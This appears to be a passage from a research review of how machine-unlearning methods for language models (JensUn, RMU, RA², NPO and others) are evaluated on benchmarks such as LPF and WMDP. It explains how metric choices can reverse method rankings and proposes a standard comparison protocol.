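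The retain data may explain part of RMU's reversal. Ling and colleagues used general Wikipedia text, whereas LPF's retain set contains only neighbours of the removed content. On LPF, RMU kept 59.1% accuracy on held-out neighbouring questions, close to the original 60.1%, but lost ten points on MMLU. However, other methods with the same retain data kept their MMLU scores, so RMU's own settings must matter too.

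A model trained with a refusal method might also fail a multiple-choice test only because it no longer answers with a letter. One of Ling and colleagues' JensUn runs on Zephyr scored the same 22.9% on ordinary MMLU, on perturbed MMLU and on MMLU after a WMDP item, which suggests that the model chose the same letter whatever the prompt. But its written answers were ruined too, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 34.8 to 0.1.

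Together, the papers show that JensUn can work well on short factual questions and that it destroyed the model at least once when applied to WMDP. They don't show whether better settings would have prevented this. Neither group tested JensUn on the other's benchmarks, and all the favourable results come from the group that also wrote *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*.

Singh and colleagues also failed to get someone else's method to work when they tried a sharpness-aware version of NPO on LPF and searched over a few settings. A method's developers know which settings matter and have a strong incentive to keep searching, so its failure as a baseline in a rival's paper is weak evidence against it.

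### Multiple choice against written answers

On LPF, JensUn and SimNPO both scored 57.7% on MMLU. Singh and colleagues also had a language model compare each unlearned model's written answers to general requests with the original model's. JensUn scored 0.48 and SimNPO 0.10, where 0.5 means equal quality.

The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. On Qwen3-8B, Ling and colleagues' gradient-difference model scored higher than JensUn on MMLU (53.1 against 26.1) but lower on TruthfulQA (12.0 against 20.0).

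Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, studied this problem across twelve methods, which they sorted into three families. Methods such as NPO push the model's output away from the original, methods such as RMU disrupt its activations, and the rest teach it to refuse. Seven of the twelve had a published test of forgetting on WMDP, all multiple choice. Fan and colleagues added questions that need a written answer.

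Fan and colleagues found that models trained with the first family of methods often forget too much and can no longer write sensible answers to questions about the forgotten material, while methods that work on activations preserve writing better. Multiple choice can't properly measure forgetting for refusal methods, because a model that would decline to answer may still rank the right letter first. Fan and colleagues also warn that aggressive training on refusals can harm utility. This fits JensUn's collapse on WMDP, although JensUn was not one of their twelve methods.

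ROUGE-L can score a wrong written answer above a correct one. If the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris", it gives 0.83 to "The capital of France is Marseille" and 0.17 to "Of France, Paris is the capital". Singh and colleagues therefore used a language model as judge. Six people checked 360 of its verdicts, and all six agreed with one another on 96.7% of them. Changing the judge or its instructions moved the forgetting scores by at most one point.

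Shared software doesn't remove these differences. OpenUnlearning, a 2025 framework by Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, combines methods, metrics and the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks, and it supports tests of the metrics. Singh and colleagues built their LPF experiments on its code, and Ling and colleagues scored TruthfulQA on its scale. The two groups still reached opposite results, because users of the framework choose their own data, settings and headline metric.

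### Average against worst case

A model may fail on a forget question but answer it correctly when it is reworded. Singh and colleagues asked each LPF question in 15 other wordings, with and without a few benign questions and answers before it, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every attempt failed. Compared with asking each question once, this raised measured knowledge by 31 points for the original model and 43 points for an RMU model.

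Switching from ROUGE to a stricter worst-case measure reportedly changes the ranking of methods on RWKU, but only slightly. The top two methods swapped places on one set of questions, and the stricter measure broke a tie on the other. The gaps between methods changed much more. Gradient difference and JensUn were almost level by ROUGE, at 1.6 and 1.8, but their worst-case scores were 22.1% and 6.1%.

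Benign knowledge is usually reported as an average, which can hide damage to particular topics. After JensUn was used to unlearn LPF, 4.2% of the model's answers to neighbouring questions were refusals or repeated fragments of a refusal. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland. On RWKU, JensUn also reduced accuracy on neighbouring fill-in-the-blank questions from 59.6% to 40.8%, a far larger loss than its MMLU score implies.

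Reactivation tests can change the ranking of methods again. After unlearning, RMU retained 12% of the LPF facts and JensUn none, but after fine-tuning on the retain questions they were level, at 24% and 23%. When Singh and colleagues doubled the number of unlearning steps, JensUn recovered only 3% and RMU 23%. Fan and colleagues found that methods which push outputs away are generally more resistant to fine-tuning on forget data, while those which disrupt activations are more resistant to unrelated fine-tuning. Results from a single attack can therefore favour either family, depending on which attack is used.

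### Familiar questions and questions made for one model

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* scores the same models on two tests. The models had all unlearned the Challenger disaster using LKF\*, the reduced corpus modelled on an earlier version of LPF. The narrow test contains only direct questions about the disaster and reuses the retain questions from training. The other test, SUITE, adds reverse and indirect questions and uses new retain questions from the same tiers of closeness.

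| Method | Facts left, narrow test | Facts left, SUITE | Benign, training questions | Benign, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 100 | 27.7 | 36.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 76.5 | 20.8 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 46.4 | 24.0 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 26.1 | 37.6 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 26.9 | 36.0 |

NPO almost tripled the model's benign knowledge score on the questions used in training, but lowered it by 15 points on new questions. NPO, PDU and gradient difference train the model on the retain answers, so it can memorise them. RMU and JensUn are designed only to keep the model as it was, and their benign scores were not inflated in this way. The revised LPF experiments use a separate set of 100 retain questions for the main comparison.

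A fixed test can miss damage that nobody anticipated, and developers can tune their models to pass it. Searching for each model's own failures avoids both problems, but the results are hard to compare. The new holes that Ko and colleagues found after every repair are an example. To compare two defences, a developer could run the same search on both models with the same number of attempts, pool the valid questions from both searches that the original model answers well, and ask both models all of them. This would also test each model on the questions that the other failed.

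### Comparing at equal forgetting

Nearly every method has a setting that controls the trade-off between forgetting and retaining benign knowledge, so a benign score means little without the forgetting score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A leaves 35% accuracy on hazardous questions and 52% on benign ones, while method B leaves 28% and 47%. A has the higher benign score, but it has also forgotten less. If strengthening A until it also reaches 28% on hazardous questions lowers its benign score to 43%, B is the better defence. Published comparisons have the same weakness, because they compare methods at different levels of forgetting.

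Ling and colleagues report two results for RMU on MUSE's Harry Potter books. One RMU model scored 17.7 for reproducing the text it was meant to forget and 53.2 on the knowledge it was meant to keep. The other scored 45.6 and 64.9. RA² scored about 55 to 57 on the knowledge to keep in both comparisons, so it did better than the first RMU model but clearly worse than the second, which had forgotten much less.

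Even small differences in forgetting can affect how two methods compare. On Zephyr, RA² led RMU by almost 13 points on MMLU questions that followed a WMDP item, but it also left slightly more hazardous knowledge (29.5% on WMDP against 27.6%). When stronger attraction brought RA² down to 28.1% on WMDP, its lead shrank to about three points. Models that differ by two points on WMDP therefore shouldn't be treated as equally unlearned. The result doesn't prove that RA²'s advantage is an artefact, because the run changed only one setting and a stronger retain term might have recovered some of the loss.

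Scores near chance cause a further difficulty. A model that has just lost its hazardous knowledge and one that has lost everything both score about 25% on WMDP. JensUn and RMU were only 1.5 points apart there on Zephyr, although one model was wrecked and the other still usable. Matching final scores is therefore not enough. Developers need to try a range of settings, including mild ones, and report

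$$U^*(\tau)=\max_{s:\,F(s)\le\tau}U(s),$$

where $F(s)$ is the removed knowledge left at setting $s$, $U(s)$ is the benign score and $\tau$ is the most removed knowledge that they will accept. This gives each method its best benign score among the settings that forget enough. They should choose the setting on one set of questions and report results on another, since picking the best of many noisy scores inflates it.

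Singh and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss on LPF, and JensUn offered the best available trade-offs across the weights they tested. Nobody appears to have published a similar trade-off curve for JensUn on WMDP, where it would settle most of the disagreement.

### Small models

Ling and colleagues and Singh and colleagues tested models with up to eight billion parameters, and *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* tested models with up to nine billion. Most other language-model experiments on defences for benign knowledge use models no larger than these, and several use models with about one billion parameters.

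Singh and colleagues see no reason why their conclusions wouldn't carry over to larger models, but they haven't tested this. Ling and colleagues expect that larger models may have more complex activations and need more anchors. Either could be right. In suppression during pretraining, DETER did less well in its smallest model, so a ranking of methods at one size may not hold at another. A larger model also has more specialised knowledge to lose, and a benchmark written for a three-billion-parameter model won't cover most of it.

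### A minimum for comparing two defences

Both defences should start from the same original model, with the same forget set, the same retain set and the same number of tuning trials. Five scores would then cover the main ways in which published comparisons mislead:

1. Removed knowledge, from written answers to several wordings of each question, counting a fact as forgotten only if all of them fail.
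2. The same score after a fixed round of benign fine-tuning, corrected for new learning where a retrained reference exists.
3. The quality of written answers to general requests.
4. Accuracy on benign questions close to the removed content that neither model saw in training.
5. Accuracy on unrelated benign questions that follow text from the removed field.

The original model needs the same tests, so that readers can see what each defence lost. Both defences have to reach the same target on the first score before the other four can be compared. Each defence also needs at least three training runs, because results for some methods vary a lot between seeds.

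For JensUn and RA², this would mean running each method on both LPF and WMDP. Both groups have released their code. A JensUn run on LPF takes about 15 minutes on two GPUs, and an RA² run on WMDP takes about five minutes on one, so most of the work would be tuning each method on the benchmark its developers did not choose.
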